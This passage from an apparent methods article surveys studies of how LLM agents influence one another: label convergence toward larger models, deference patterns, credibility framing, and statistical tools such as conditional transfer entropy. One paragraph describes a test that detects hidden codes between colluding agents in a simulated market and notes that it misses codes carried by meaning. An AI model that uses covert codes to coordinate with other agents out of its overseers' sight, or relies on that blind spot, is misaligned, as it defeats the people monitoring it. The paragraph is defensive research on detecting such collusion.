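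The experiment included 108 trials for each of seven model families. The large model's label won most often in every family, and in 78% of the trials for Gemma 4. Labels rotated among the models, so a preference for a particular string can't explain the result. When three models of similar size from different families played, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, with no clear favourite.

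The experiment supports the causal claim that giving a label to the large model makes that label more likely to win, but it doesn't show which message changed which agent. A label can win because the large model's agents convince others or because they resist change themselves. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. They estimated the strength of this tendency from the same games they used it to explain, so they describe its agreement with the outcomes as a consistency check rather than an independent prediction.

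*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* (ICML 2026) examines which models give way during disagreements. In the observational data, smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time. The researchers also intervened by rotating the answers and changing the system prompts. When they rotated the answers, larger models deferred to smaller ones more often, so model identity may not fully explain who defers. Changing the system prompts could also change the pattern.

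Batra and colleagues kept a peer's argument the same and changed only how the prompt described the peer. Describing the peer's track record as strong instead of poor multiplied the odds that the agent chose the peer's answer over its own previous one by about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied those odds by about 1.1 for Qwen, 1.0 for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma.

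In 4,335 replays, Li and colleagues varied the complexity and politeness of a speaker's language. Neither changed how much other agents trusted the speaker. Simpler and more elaborate language each changed votes about four percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, but neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Denamganaï's partner-against-outsider test checks for hidden codes between agents. It replays a logged prompt, with the message reworded but its meaning preserved, to the intended partner and to a fresh copy of the same model that lacks the partner's private instructions and memory. If only the partner's action changes, the partner was probably responding to a code in the wording. In a simulated market, the test distinguished pairs that used such a code from pairs that didn't. It can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning,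 because the rewording preserves that meaning.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The wording of one speaker's messages | How politely agents spoke in ordinary games |
| Batra and colleagues | Access to peers' replies, their content and their stated source | How agreement developed during long debates |
| Minegishi and colleagues | The mix of models and their starting labels | How the labels in the agents' memories shifted during each game |
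| *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* | The rotation of answers and the system prompts | Who deferred to whom |
| Denamganaï | The wording of a message and which agent received it | The original market runs |
| Lee and Park | The models and the number of firms | Which firm's prices predicted another's |

### When only a log is available

Observational tests are sometimes the best option. The developer may not have saved the agents' contexts, the model may no longer be available, or the agents may belong to someone else. Some conversations include people, who can't be restored to an earlier state. When influence builds gradually over hundreds of turns, replaying them may also take too much compute.

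When neither intervention nor back-door adjustment is possible, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend transfer entropy conditioned on the target's other direct causes, including the relevant part of its own past, as the next best choice. They emphasise that the result is neither a direct nor an exact measure of causal effect. Transfer entropy without conditioning on the other causes is unsuitable because it can't separate correlation from causal effect.

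In the same automaton, unconditioned transfer entropy was positive between cells two positions apart, although information could travel only one position per step. Conditioning on the cells in between reduced it to zero. For agents, the equivalent precaution is to exclude sources that X could not have read, according to the exposure graph, except as negative controls.

The wording of a result should match the evidence behind it. The numbers below are illustrative, apart from those in the worked replay:

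| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A significant conditional transfer entropy score | "In these 12 runs, Y's earlier verdicts improved predictions of X's next verdict by 0.08 bits, given X's last three verdicts and the shared documents." |
| No significant score | "We found no predictive link. The test would have detected a link of 0.05 bits about 80% of the time." |
| A replay of one decision | "Removing Y's message lowered X's rate of adopting the position in its next reply from 75% to 45% (95% interval for the difference: 10 to 50 percentage points)." |
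| Reruns of many whole conversations | "Removing Y's first message lowered the share of runs that ended in agreement from 70% to 50% on this task." |

"Influenced" is appropriate for the two results from interventions, but "predicted" is more accurate for the observational result. For that result, the analyst should also name any common driver they could not measure.
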